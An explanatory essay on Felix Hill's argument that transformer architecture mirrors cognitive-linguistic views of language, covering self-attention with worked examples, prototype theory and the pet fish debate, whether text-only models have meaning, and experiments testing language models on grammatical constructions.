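# Felix Hill's case that transformers are good models of human language

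## The lectures, the paper and how a transformer works

Felix Hill, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, argued that the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, matches what one school of linguists believes about human language. In a short note, *Why transformers are obviously good models of language* (2024), he argued that the success of transformers over rival kinds of program is circumstantial evidence for that school's theories. He thought linguists should at least examine those theories more closely and might come to regard them as the best available.

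The linguists Hill sided with mostly work in cognitive linguistics, which holds that people learn language through use, with the same general mental abilities they apply to everything else. Their main opponents work in generative linguistics, which Noam Chomsky founded and which explains language by an unconscious system of rules resting partly on innate knowledge. Hill, who came to this old dispute from outside, takes a position in it when he claims that transformers are good models of language.

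Hill took undergraduate and master's degrees in pure maths at Oxford and a PhD in computer science at Cambridge, according to the biography in his slides for *Deep Learning for Language Understanding*. A less reliable profile, me.sh's *Felix Hill*, adds a master's in linguistics from Cambridge. The UCL Centre for AI's notice for the *UCL x DeepMind Deep Learning Lecture* says he turned towards language because of the "PDP" books of James McClelland and David Rumelhart, psychologists who argued in the 1980s that thinking arises from many simple units working in parallel. At Cambridge he worked with Anna Korhonen on how neural networks can learn from raw text, and he visited Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal. He joined DeepMind in 2016, later led a team there on language and general intelligence, and died in late 2024, as his friend and collaborator Kyunghyun Cho recorded in *Bye, Felix*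 (2024).

### The record of talks and texts

Hill worked towards the argument for about a decade. In the subtitle of a May 2015 Cambridge talk, *Deep consequences*, he already claimed that syntax "as we know it" isn't a thing. In 2018 he and Stephen Clark taught a course to Cambridge master's students. On its web page, *Deep Learning for Language Processing*, Hill called the question of why neural networks suit language at all "sometimes overlooked".

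Hill gave his fullest public answer in a 2020 lecture for a series run jointly by University College London and DeepMind. UCL scheduled it for 16 March, and DeepMind released the hour-and-a-half video on 22 June under a slightly different title, *Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing*. Hill first described how meaning behaves in ordinary sentences, then went through the parts of the transformer and matched them to what he had described.

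Two years later he spoke at Imperial College London. ICARL's *Invited Speakers*, a list of speakers in a seminar series there, dates the talk to 12 October 2022 and gives its title as "How knowing language can make general AI systems smarter". The abstract describes three studies of what language does for an artificial learner. In the first, agents with linguistic knowledge explored their surroundings more effectively. In the second, agents that learned from explanations solved harder problems. The third suggested that the uneven way words occur in natural text, with a few very common and many appearing in bursts, might explain why large language models pick up new tasks from a prompt. All three concern the benefits of language for AI and do not directly address whether the transformer resembles the human capacity for language.

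The note is dated 8 August 2024, but Hill asked readers to cite it as Hill (2023), and he seems to have written it that year. There appears to be no public abstract or recording of a lecture with the note's title. Hill also wrote a related piece, "What deep learning can teach us about linguistics and science", which begins with an attack on Chomskyan linguistics, and a last essay, "The Bittersweet Lesson", in 2024.

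During the same period, Hill also worked on machines that connect words to things. At Stanford in September 2017, in *Grounded language learning in simulated worlds*, he described a neural network that learned nouns, adjectives and short instructions by acting in a simulated three-dimensional world. This work is relevant here because Hill never claimed that text alone supplies everything a speaker knows.

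### How a transformer processes a sentence

In the 2020 lecture, Hill explained the transformer using the sentence "the beetle drove off". A beetle can be an insect or a Volkswagen. A reader infers from the verb that this one is a car, and the network has to reach the same result by arithmetic.

The first step turns words into numbers. A model has a fixed vocabulary of V words (in current models, mostly pieces of words), and for each one it stores a list of D numbers, called an embedding. The first layer therefore has V × D adjustable numbers. With 50,000 words and 100 numbers per word, that makes five million. These numbers start out random, and training adjusts them, along with all the other adjustable numbers in the network, to reduce the errors in the model's predictions. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

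Hill pointed out that this part is old. In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), the psychologist Jeff Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences. He then looked at the numbers the network had learned for each word. Although nobody had given it a list of word classes, the numbers grouped verbs with verbs and nouns with nouns, and words with similar meanings were close together within those groups.

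The embedding of "beetle" is the same in every sentence, whether the word means the insect or the car. It also doesn't encode the word's position. The operations that follow treat the input as an unordered collection, so without position information, each word would get the same result in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog". The transformer therefore adds to each embedding a second list of numbers that depends only on position. In the original 2017 design, these numbers lie between −1 and 1 and come from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. Later models encode position in other ways.

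Next comes self-attention, the operation that lets one word's representation draw on the others. It uses three grids of learned numbers, or matrices, which Hill wrote as W<sub>q</sub>, W<sub>k</sub> and W<sub>v</sub>. Multiplying the embedding of "beetle" by each matrix gives three new lists, the query, the key and the value:

q = e<sub>beetle</sub>W<sub>q</sub>, k = e<sub>beetle</sub>W<sub>k</sub>, v = e<sub>beetle</sub>W<sub>v</sub>

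The names "query", "key" and "value" come from looking things up. In a library catalogue, the query would be the search term, the key would be the label on a record, and the value would be its contents. The same three matrices produce these three lists for every word.

To update "beetle", the network compares its query with the key of each word in the sentence, its own included. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. A large total means a close match. The network divides each total by the square root of the length of the key, which keeps the scores from growing merely because the lists are long. A function called softmax then turns the scores s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on into positive weights that add up to 1:

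weight of word i = exp(s<sub>i</sub>) / (exp(s<sub>1</sub>) + exp(s<sub>2</sub>) + …)

Finally, the network multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds the results. Self-attention contributes this sum to the new representation of "beetle".

Suppose the scaled scores for "beetle" against the four words are 0, 1, 2 and 0, and the values have only two axes, one for "insect" and one for "car". The value for "beetle" is split evenly between them, at (0.5, 0.5). The value for "drove" is entirely on the car axis, at (0, 1), and the other two words contribute nothing to either axis.

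| Word | Scaled score | Weight | Value (insect, car) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| beetle | 1 | 0.22 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.11, 0.11) |
| drove | 2 | 0.61 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.61) |
| off | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mix for "beetle" | | | | (0.11, 0.72) |

The exponentials of the scores are 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 12.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The result is much closer to the car sense than to the insect sense, although the embedding of "beetle" was balanced between them. If "crawled" replaces "drove", with the same score and a value of (1, 0), the mix becomes (0.72, 0.11), which represents an insect. A real model has hundreds or thousands of axes, few of which can be labelled as neatly as "car", but the arithmetic is the same. The model also has to learn to give "drove" a high score. Training adjusts W<sub>q</sub>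 and W<sub>k</sub> until useful pairs of words score highly, without a programmer writing a rule that verbs settle the meaning of their subjects.

The network does this calculation for all four words at once, so four lists go in and four come out. It also runs several versions of the calculation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own three matrices. Hill's diagram has four heads, so with 100 numbers per word, each head produces a list of 25. The network joins the four lists end to end and multiplies the result by another matrix, which gives a list of 100 numbers again. One head may link "beetle" to its verb while another links it to "the".

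A feedforward step follows attention and works on each word separately. It expands the word's list of numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the list back to its former size. Attention and feedforward together make one layer. A transformer is a stack of these layers, each starting from the output of the one below. The numbers for "beetle" at the top of the stack are a contextual representation, which means they still belong to that word but now depend on the whole sentence.

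A skip connection around each of the two steps adds the step's input to its output, which preserves the earlier information alongside the new. If "beetle" entered the attention step at (0.5, 0.5) on our two axes and attention produced (0.11, 0.72), the sum would be (0.61, 1.22). The car reading is still stronger, but the insect reading remains, and a later layer could strengthen it if the next sentence suggested an insect.

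### Models that work only from left to right

The beetle calculation assumes that a word can draw on later words. This is true of BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that took up a large part of Hill's lecture, but not of GPT-style models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT use. GPT-style models learn by predicting the next word, and if each position could draw on later words, it would have access to the answer. To prevent this, a causal mask removes every later word from the calculation before softmax.

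With the mask in place, "beetle" can draw only on "the" and on itself. The scores 0 and 1 give weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and the mix is (0.37, 0.37), a tie. Adding layers does not break the tie, because the mask applies in every layer. The car reading can first form at "drove", whose query can match the key of "beetle", and is then available to every later word. So a GPT-type model can still interpret the sentence correctly, but the clarified meaning is in the representations of later words. Hill's picture of "beetle" itself turning into a car therefore describes BERT more accurately than the models that have since become dominant.

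### Which part answers to which property of language

Hill had opened the lecture by using everyday examples to show four properties of language. He added a fifth when he came to BERT. The table shows which part of the transformer, or of its training, he matched to each property.

| Property of language | One of Hill's examples | What Hill paired with it |
|---|---|---|
| Words are not discrete symbols | a person's face, a clock face, to face one's demons | Embeddings; several attention heads |
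| Disambiguation depends on context | one handwritten squiggle, read as "w" in "went" and "ev" in "event" | Self-attention |
| Important interactions can be non-local | "The man who ate the pepper sneezed" | Self-attention; many layers |
| How meanings combine depends on those meanings | red wine, a red pen, a pet fish | Skip connections; matrices applied to embeddings |
| Understanding balances input with knowledge | "Time flies like an arrow", "Fruit flies like a banana" | Pretraining on large amounts of text |

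In the third example, "the pepper sneezed" appears as an unbroken string of words, yet every reader knows that the man sneezed. In the fourth, red wine can be nearly black, and a red pen may be red only in its ink. A typical pet is brown, white or black and a typical fish is silver or grey, but a typical pet fish is orange, so the colour comes from neither word. A program that combined every adjective and noun by one fixed rule would get such phrases wrong.

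The pairings vary in strength. Self-attention fits the second and third properties closely, and it also set the transformer apart from its predecessors. Recurrent networks, the previous standard, read a sentence one word at a time and had to carry "man" in memory through "who ate the pepper" until they reached "sneezed". Self-attention connects the two words in a single step, however far apart they are.

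Embeddings capture the overlap between the senses of "face" well enough, but they cannot explain why transformers beat older neural networks, because neural language models had used them since the early 1990s, as Hill pointed out. The same is true of multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, his general answer to how one function can treat "red wine" and "red pen" differently. Both features distinguish neural networks from programs that manipulate symbols by rule. Hill also suggested that the attention heads might keep different senses of a word separate, but he offered this as a guess about what training could produce.

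The pairing of skip connections with the fourth property is the loosest of all. Hill was referring to what psychologists call top-down influence. A listener works out that the phrase is about a pet fish, and this expectation changes how the listener pictures the fish. A skip connection carries the original word upwards, so that a higher layer has both the raw input and a provisional interpretation and can adjust one in the light of the other, but nothing in a transformer travels back down. Hill called this "rudimentary" and "not a perfect model". Engineers had taken up skip connections in image recognition because they made very deep networks easier to train, not for any reason to do with language.

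The fifth row concerns training. To see that "time flies like an arrow" describes how time passes, while "fruit flies like a banana" describes what some insects enjoy, a reader needs to know something about insects and arrows, and about sentences with the same pattern, such as "John works like a Trojan" or "Grandma likes a good cuppa". BERT gets a substitute for this experience from two training exercises. Its developers picked out 15 per cent of the words in running text, hid most of them and trained the network to predict them from the remaining text. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence had really followed another. For example, "It began to rain" could plausibly follow "Sid went outside", but "Unfortunately it wasn't" could not. Neither exercise needs people to label the answers, so training material is almost unlimited. A second, much shorter round of training then adapts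 the network to a particular task.

With pretraining, the best score on GLUE, a collection of language tests that Hill had helped to create, rose from under 60 per cent to about 85 between 2018 and 2019. But other networks can be pretrained too. Hill credited ELMo, a recurrent network that came shortly before BERT, with showing the promise of the method. The fifth pairing is therefore evidence that a great deal of knowledge about language and the world can come from exposure to text, which suits cognitive linguistics well. It is weaker evidence that the transformer's design resembles anything in a human speaker.

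By the end of the lecture, Hill had amended the list to say that background knowledge does not always come from language. For the knowledge that comes from elsewhere, he looked to agents that learn by moving around a simulated world. He also named abilities that the models of 2020 did not capture at all, including understanding what another person intends. His last diagrams contrasted two views of comprehension. In the older one, which he called the pipeline view, comprehension proceeds from letters to words to syntax to meaning, and each stage finishes before the next begins. In the one he preferred, meaning comes from combining the incoming words and their context with general knowledge.

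## Word meaning, context and reference

In Hill's account, a word starts with a typical meaning, the surrounding words adjust it, and the way two meanings combine depends on the meanings themselves. This last claim conflicts with a well-known argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The account also leaves open whether a program trained only on text can mean anything by its words.

### Embeddings as prototypes

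The first step draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who argued in the 1970s that many categories have a natural middle level of detail, called the basic level. Infants learn "apple", "fish" and "knife" more easily than narrower words such as "salmon" or broader ones such as "animal". Rosch also held that some members of a category are better examples than others. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. They are also quicker to confirm that a cow is a mammal than that a beluga whale is, according to Del Pinal's *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*. Psychologists call the most typical case the category's prototype.

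Hill proposed that a word's embedding reflects its prototypical meaning. The network uses the embedding only when the word appears, and every time it does, so the embedding represents what the word brings to every sentence. His strongest example is "face". In the 2020 lecture, he took the face on a person's head as the prototype, gave it four features and showed that each of the other senses keeps some of them.

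| Feature | "the look on her face" | "the clock face" | "to face his demons" | "new faces in the office" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the most important side | yes | yes | | |
| Represents the person | yes | | | yes |
| Informs or communicates | yes | yes | | |
| Points forward in a confrontation | yes | | yes | |

Because the senses overlap, one list of numbers can serve as a starting point for all of them. The idea works less well for a word like "bat", whose two main senses have nothing in common. Training pulls a word's embedding towards every context in which the word occurs, so the result is something like an average. Suppose 70 per cent of the uses of "bat" in the training text refer to the object for hitting balls and 30 per cent to the animal. With one axis for each sense, the average is (0.7, 0.3), which does not correspond to any real bat. The category "bird", by contrast, has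 real members near its centre, such as robins.

The network can still use the average, because an embedding has hundreds of numbers and can hold both senses along different directions. Attention can then strengthen one of them, as it did with "beetle". But such an embedding is more like a dictionary entry with several definitions than a prototype.

Hill also offered little evidence for this step. He set a drawing of Rosch's bird category beside a map of embeddings, but the map came from word2vec, which predates the transformer, and he did not measure whether "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. The embedding layer also gives the basic level no special status, since "salmon", "fish" and "animal" each get a list of numbers of the same length.

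### Meaning in context

The second step has firmer support. After the first layer of self-attention, the numbers for a word combine its typical meaning with those of its neighbours, and each further layer adjusts the mixture. Hill named Elman's 1990 network as the forerunner. Elman recorded the network's internal state just after it had read a word, so the numbers he grouped into nouns, verbs and finer classes also reflected the preceding words. However, he had generated the sentences from predefined classes of words, so the network was recovering categories that he had put there. ELMo first showed in 2018, on a huge body of natural text, that representations of words in context work better than fixed ones.

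Contextual representations can also capture differences too fine for a dictionary to list as separate senses. English uses "ball" for many objects that French divides into *balles* and *ballons*. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2019) pointed out that representing "ball" with slightly different numbers in different English sentences helps a program choose the right French word.

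Hill went further and doubted that it is useful to think of a word as having a meaning of its own beyond its prototype. He thought the same of sentences, since people almost never use them in isolation. A 2015 program called SkipThought represented each sentence as a single list of numbers, or vector, which it learned by predicting the next sentence. Hill, Cho and Korhonen thought this made the meaning of a sentence depend too much on its surroundings, so they added dictionary definitions and images to the training. The computer scientist Ray Mooney objected that it should not be possible to cram the whole meaning of a sentence into one vector, and Hill came to agree. A transformer avoids this problem by keeping a separate vector for every word.

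### Pet fish and the argument against prototypes

For the third step, Hill added "carnivorous plant" to the example of the pet fish. A plant is green, has leaves and grows, and a carnivore eats meat and has sharp teeth. A carnivorous plant keeps the leaves and the teeth, but it eats insects, which we wouldn't expect from either word. Hill concluded that combining meanings probably draws on general knowledge too.

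Fodor and his colleague Ernie Lepore had used the same pet fish example to argue that concepts cannot be prototypes. They held that people can understand an unlimited number of new phrases only because the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together, a principle called compositionality. But the prototype of "pet fish" does not follow from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish", because a goldfish is a typical pet fish but a poor example of both a pet and a fish. In *The red herring and the pet fish*, Fodor and Lepore (1996) argued that the problem arises even in the simplest phrases, and they had almost no doubt that statistical theories of concepts are wrong.

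*A Compositional Explanation of the 'Pet Fish' Phenomenon* (2015) illustrates the difficulty with a goldfish that scores 0.5 for typicality as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. A standard rule for combining graded categories takes the lower of the first two scores, which gives 0.5. Any average of the two also gives 0.5. In experiments, people did not rate goldfish as more typical of pet fish than of fish, which weakens this famous example. The argument doesn't depend on it, however, because other combinations do show the effect.

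Hill therefore agreed with Fodor about the example, but he kept prototypes, which Fodor and Lepore had rejected while keeping compositionality. He instead rejected the idea that meanings combine by a simple operation that ignores what those meanings are.

Defenders of prototypes have several replies, but some don't help Hill. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in their *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, suggested that a concept might have two parts, a core that fixes what it refers to and a prototype for recognising examples quickly. Only the cores would need to combine. But a transformer stores one list of numbers for each word, with no separate core, and Hill doubted that words have much fixed meaning beyond the prototype.

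*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) raises another possibility, that "pet fish" is common enough to have its own prototype. That may be true, but it can't explain phrases that nobody has heard before. In 2000, the psychologists Johnson and Keil asked people to list the features of an "arctic bicycle", and people mentioned spiked tyres, which aren't typical of the Arctic or of bicycles.

Del Pinal's reply is the closest to what a transformer does. He argued that people store a great deal of information about each word and that context selects part of it before the meanings are combined. "Gold" brings yellow to mind when the sentence is about colour, but not when it is about how easily the metal bends. In "pet fish", "pet" shifts from companionship towards decoration, and "fish" shifts from trout towards small ornamental species. A uniform rule then combines the adjusted meanings into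 something like a small ornamental fish. Slower reasoning from general knowledge fills in the rest, such as the spiked tyres.

Some experimental evidence supports this division of labour. McElree, Murphy and Ochoa measured how quickly people could judge statements such as "water pistols have triggers", which is true of pistols in general, and "water pistols are harmless", which is true only of the combination. Information of the second kind became available only about 84 milliseconds after the first. Del Pinal took this as limited support for the view that some features of a combination arise during ordinary language processing. He knew of no experiment that had timed features like the spiked tyres, which on his account should take much longer.

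A transformer also applies the same matrices to every pair of words and lets "pet" and "fish" alter each other. But Del Pinal let context influence only single words, whereas a transformer adjusts everything at every layer and can bring in general knowledge from its training at any point. Del Pinal thought such freedom would produce meanings that sentences do not have. For example, "Mary stopped the apple" cannot mean that she stopped eating it, even when that would be the most sensible reading. A transformer has to learn such limits from examples.

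Context-sensitive combination therefore answers Fodor and Lepore's pet fish argument, because a system can start from the typical meanings of two words and arrive at something typical of neither. Anyone who understands "purple apple" and "red ball" can also understand "red apple", and a fixed rule of combination would explain why. A transformer may learn to do the same, but its design does not provide the guarantee that Fodor and Lepore wanted. McClelland and colleagues accepted this and described compositionality as "predominant and approximate, not universal or absolute". Whether the lack of a guarantee is a fault depends on how regular human understanding is.

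### Can a model learn meaning from text?

So far the question has been how meanings change and combine inside a network. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, denied that a network trained only on text has any meanings to combine. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The form of language is whatever people can observe of it, such as marks on a page or sounds.
2. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, namely what the speaker intends to communicate.
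3. A language model learns only from form.
4. Form alone does not contain enough information to work out that relation.
5. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it has.

Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with a story about two English speakers who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies and eventually cuts in, pretending to be one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only answer with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it does not know what a coconut or a rope is. When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help her. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the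 time, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Their fourth premise has a long history. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad pointed out that nobody who knows no Chinese could learn the language from a Chinese dictionary alone, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words. He called this the symbol grounding problem. In *Language Writ Large* (2025), he applied it to ChatGPT, arguing that the program does not understand, because nothing connects its words to the world through the senses and action. He also said he was surprised by how much it can do.

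In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the Berkeley psychologist Steven Piantadosi and Hill argued against the second premise. They began by arguing that reference, the link between a word and a thing, does not determine meaning. "Justice" refers to no object anyone can point to, and "perpetual motion machine" refers to nothing, yet people understand both. Even "postage stamp" is not tied to a particular sort of object. A country could issue stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because a stamp is something people buy and attach to a letter to have it delivered.

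Their next premise is that meaning lies largely in such connections between concepts, which philosophers call conceptual role. For example, most people who use the equation "force equals mass times acceleration" could say little about what force or mass ultimately is. The equation means something to them because they know how the three quantities depend on one another.

They then argued that these connections leave traces in text, because people's concepts shape what they write. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. In the same way, a model might recover some of the relations between concepts from the sentences those concepts shaped.

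The last premise is that language models have recovered some of them. Piantadosi and Hill cited work in which a model trained only on text represented colour words so that the relations between them resembled, in key respects, those between the colours themselves. In other work they cited, a few examples linking words to things were enough to align a model's internal structure with the structure of the real world. They concluded that language models already have part of what makes human concepts meaningful, and that reference is one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words but not others.

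The colour results are the best evidence against Bender and Koller's fourth premise, because they suggest that text contains much of the structure and that a few examples from the world could supply the rest. Without those examples, however, nothing determines which colour the word "red" stands for, and Piantadosi and Hill agreed that the octopus could not pick out a coconut.

Piantadosi and Hill's examples of words without referents weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to, because Bender and Koller had defined meaning by the speaker's intent and allowed that people can intend to talk about bank accounts or imaginary worlds. Whether a model intends anything is a harder question. Piantadosi and Hill replied that a model's internal states cause its words, and that it probably does some implicit planning. The first claim is true of any program that computes its output from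 internal states, and they offered the second as a judgement of what is likely.

Much of the later debate concerns intention. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need the right kind of intention behind them to be meaningful, and that language models cannot plausibly have it. It rejects the reply that appeals to conceptual role, but accepts that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from a model's outputs.

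Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argued that a model's words can refer. On the causal theory of names, people today can refer to Aristotle because a chain of speakers links their use of the name to the man, and a model that takes the name from human text may join that chain. If Koch is right, reference does not require a model to perceive anything, which would undermine Bender and Koller's argument from the opposite direction to Hill's. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replied that Koch's strategy is needlessly controversial. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, went much further than Koch or Hill and argued that human language isn't grounded in the world.

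Bender and Koller's argument also applies to fewer systems than it once did. They excluded models whose training data include more than form, and said that photographs, or programs paired with their correct outputs, could supply some grounding. Many of today's models learn from images, people's ratings of their answers and running code. Such models also give sensible advice about bears, so the practical prediction has held up less well than the principle behind it.

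Piantadosi and Hill wrote that if meaning lies in the relations between a model's internal states, it can't be determined from the model's architecture or training data. This is a problem for Hill's own note, which argues mainly from architecture. An embedding could be in the right place to be a prototype without working as one, and researchers would have to examine the numbers in trained models to find out whether it does.

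### What text leaves out

The 2020 lecture ended with an experiment on knowledge that does not come from text. Hill and his colleagues filled simulated rooms with furniture and toys and sent an artificial agent through them. Afterwards, a separate component had to answer a question about the room, such as the colour of the table or the number of rubber ducks, using only the agent's memory. The agent did not know the question in advance, and the answers played no part in its training, so it had to pick up general knowledge of the room. Hill compared two ways of encouraging this. Agents that learned to predict the pixels they would see next remembered enough for the component to answer well, but agents that learned only to tell a real future view from a random one did not.

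McClelland and colleagues gave the theory behind this work. They argued that people understand situations, and that words are only one source of clues to them. Someone who reads that John spread jam on some bread and that the knife had been dipped in poison infers, without being told, that the bread is now dangerous. People also combine words with what they see as they listen. They look at a full glass when they hear "the man will drink" and at an empty one when they hear "the man drank". McClelland and colleagues therefore called for an integrated system in which language, vision, context and memory constrain one another.

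It also reported that experience of a simulated world can help with compositionality. An agent learned to lift 20 objects but to put only ten of them in a particular place. When told to put the other ten there, it succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Systems that saw the world from a fixed viewpoint or through still images did significantly worse on new instructions. The set of objects and commands was small, but the result supports Hill's view that acting in a world teaches a learner to recombine what it knows.

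In the note, Hill conceded two faults in transformers, the first being that they state falsehoods with as much authority as truths. He thought that fixing this might require models with far more grounding in a world where they could slowly acquire notions of true and false. The fault persists in late 2026, but grounding may not be the only remedy. Piantadosi and Hill cited work in which large models could estimate how likely they were to answer a given question correctly. Such a model could decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which would make confident falsehoods rarer without giving the model a notion of truth.

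The second fault was forgetfulness. Hill wrote that if a user quarrels with a chatbot on a Friday, the chatbot is unlikely to remember it on Monday, though he left readers to decide whether that is a bad thing. McClelland and colleagues, who updated their paper to cover the 2020 model GPT-3, had compared the problem to damage to the medial temporal lobe, which stores new experiences. GPT-3 could use a new word correctly within a conversation but lost it when the conversation ended. The researchers proposed a separate memory that the network could search by attention. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT now have a simpler version, which saves details from one conversation and adds them to the text the model receives in a later one. This lets an assistant remember Friday's quarrel if the feature saved it, but it doesn't change the network's weights.

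## Syntax, constructions and distance between words

How words adjust one another's meanings depends on how they fit together, which linguists call syntax. Hill's first public position was that syntax, at least as linguists described it, did not exist.

### Syntax as expectation

In the abstract for his Cambridge talk of 29 May 2015, Hill argued that neural networks offered a sounder way to find the principles behind language than earlier methods. These networks learn what words and phrases mean while learning how to group and combine them, which he thought loosely resembled how people learn. His latest evidence was a recurrent network that answered general-knowledge questions.

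In the note, Hill called the claim "somewhat brazen" and corrected it, saying that people do have strong expectations about how words should relate to each other. These expectations let a listener grasp most sentences at once and explain why some are surprising. Hill was happy to call them syntax. His objection in 2015 was to the usual way of describing them, in which small groups of highly trained linguists analysed sentences by consulting their own intuitions. He thought that people recruited from a few universities might share biases, and that programs built on their analyses hardly ever worked better in practice.

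The second complaint is about engineering. A correct account of grammar could still be useless to a translation program that had already learned the same regularities from text. Hill's corrected view also leaves open whether the expectations concern strings of words or, as generative linguists believe, phrases nested inside other phrases.

### Several readings at once

Hill thought transformers were especially suited to sentences that a reader has to reinterpret. In "time flies like an arrow", "flies" is a verb and "like" means "in the manner of", but in "fruit flies like a banana", "flies" is a noun and "like" is the verb. *The Bittersweet Lesson* (Hill, 2024) points out that Dictionary.com lists 34 senses of "like" and compares understanding such a sentence to a search through the possible senses.

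In Hill's account, a transformer does this search in a single pass. The early layers use their parallel attention heads to compute several analyses of the sentence. The deeper layers compare these with the original words, which the skip connections have preserved, and find the analysis that fits best. He called this "recurrence in depth", because each layer processes the sentence again.

He likened the process to coercion, an idea from construction grammar. This branch of cognitive linguistics treats a language as a stock of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and meaning that range from single words to abstract sentence patterns. Hill's example, "They sneezed the foam off the cappuccino", comes from the linguist Adele Goldberg. "Sneeze" does not normally take an object or describe moving something, yet readers understand that the foam left the coffee. Construction grammarians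 explain this by the sentence pattern, which is also found in "she pushed the cup off the table". The pattern itself means that someone causes something to move somewhere, and a verb that lacks this meaning acquires it when used in the pattern.

A model like BERT might interpret the verb as follows. The embedding of "sneezed" represents a sudden burst of air, with no object. In the early layers, attention links the verb to "they", "foam" and "off". The training text contains many sentences with the same structure and verbs such as "wiped" and "knocked", so a later layer can add the sense of causing movement. The skip connection preserves the verb's original meaning, and the final representation combines the two.

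A GPT-type model can't reinterpret "sneezed" this way, because the causal mask keeps it from drawing on "foam", just as it kept "beetle" from drawing on "drove". The model has to reinterpret the verb later, at "foam", "off" and "cappuccino". In "fruit flies like a banana", the words that settle the meaning also come last. Human readers can't use words they haven't reached either, although they can look back.

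Hill's picture of parallel readings is also too simple. If "like" has 34 senses and "flies" has two, there are 68 combinations, but the larger version of BERT has only 16 heads in each layer. Each layer merges the results of its heads, so a transformer that holds several readings must hold them together in each word's list of numbers, not one per head. The deeper layers receive the input only as part of a sum with everything that earlier layers have added, and they have to learn how to recover the original word from that sum.

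Hill admitted that he was "squinting somewhat" when he compared this to coercion, and he didn't measure anything. He also suggested that the most common patterns of activity in a transformer's early layers might be constructions, and other researchers have looked for constructions in trained models.

### Experiments on constructions

*Hybrid Human-LLM Corpus Construction and LLM Evaluation for Rare Linguistic Phenomena* (Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze, 2024) summarises the study that comes closest to Hill's idea, by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues put verbs into constructions that did not suit them and found that the verbs' contextual representations moved closer to that of a verb typical of the construction. This is what coercion ought to look like inside a network, but it doesn't show that the network compared rival readings along the way.

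Hill cited *CxGBERT* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2020), which concluded that BERT has a significant amount of information about constructions. In one test, a program trained on 500 examples used BERT's representations to judge whether two sentences contained the same construction, and it was right about 85 per cent of the time. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) pointed out two weaknesses: an algorithm had chosen the constructions and no linguist had checked them, and the accuracy varied greatly with how common a construction was.

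A model can also recognise a construction without being able to use its meaning. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, tested BERT and two related models on the pattern in the paper's title. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers to tell "The harder the two cats fight" from "The harder two fight the cats", which has the same words but not the construction. From the third layer upwards, the classifier could separate such pairs for all three models. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the construction's meaning. For example, given a text saying that the stronger you are, the faster you are, and that one person is stronger than another, a model had to fill in how their speeds compared. None of the three did better than chance.

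Later models did better on meaning. In a 2024 study, Weissweiler, Köksal and Schütze collected 765 sentences like the one about the foam and asked various models whether the object was moving, then replaced the verb with "throw" and asked again. The best model, Mixtral 8x7b, correctly answered yes both times for 69.75 per cent of the sentences, and GPT-4 did so for 57.07 per cent. The researchers considered this a poor result for every model. However, GPT-4 failed on another 31.7 per cent even with "throw", which suggests that it had trouble with the question rather than the construction. Excluding those sentences raises its success rate to about 84 per cent.

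*Beyond Memorization* (Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues, 2025) added a harder test. "I brushed my hair smooth" means that the brushing made the hair smooth. "A famous emperor buried scholars alive" has the same grammatical form, but the burial did not make the scholars alive. OpenAI's o1 judged what followed from sentences of the first kind with 90 per cent accuracy, the same as people. On sentences of the second kind, its accuracy fell to 46 per cent, while people's fell only to 83 per cent. Coercion therefore requires the reader both to attach a meaning to a pattern and to notice when the words rule that meaning out. The second step is the comparison with the input that Hill described.

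*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested language models on nine constructions, asking, for instance, who gave and who received in "N1 bought N2 a gift", where N1 and N2 stand for various names. GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, although the researchers had used a version of GPT-5 to write the sentences, which may have helped it. Open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some. When made-up words replaced the real ones in four constructions, one of these models, Llama 3.1, scored much lower but still slightly above chance, so it had learned something about the patterns themselves but relied heavily on familiar words.

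Their results also offer some evidence about the effect of the causal mask. RoBERTa-large, which like BERT can use words in both directions, scored 67.4 per cent, while Pythia-410m, a left-to-right model of similar size, scored 54.4 per cent despite about five times as much training text. The two models differ in other ways, so the mask may not be the whole cause, but the gap is consistent with reinterpretation being easier when a model can use the words that follow a verb.

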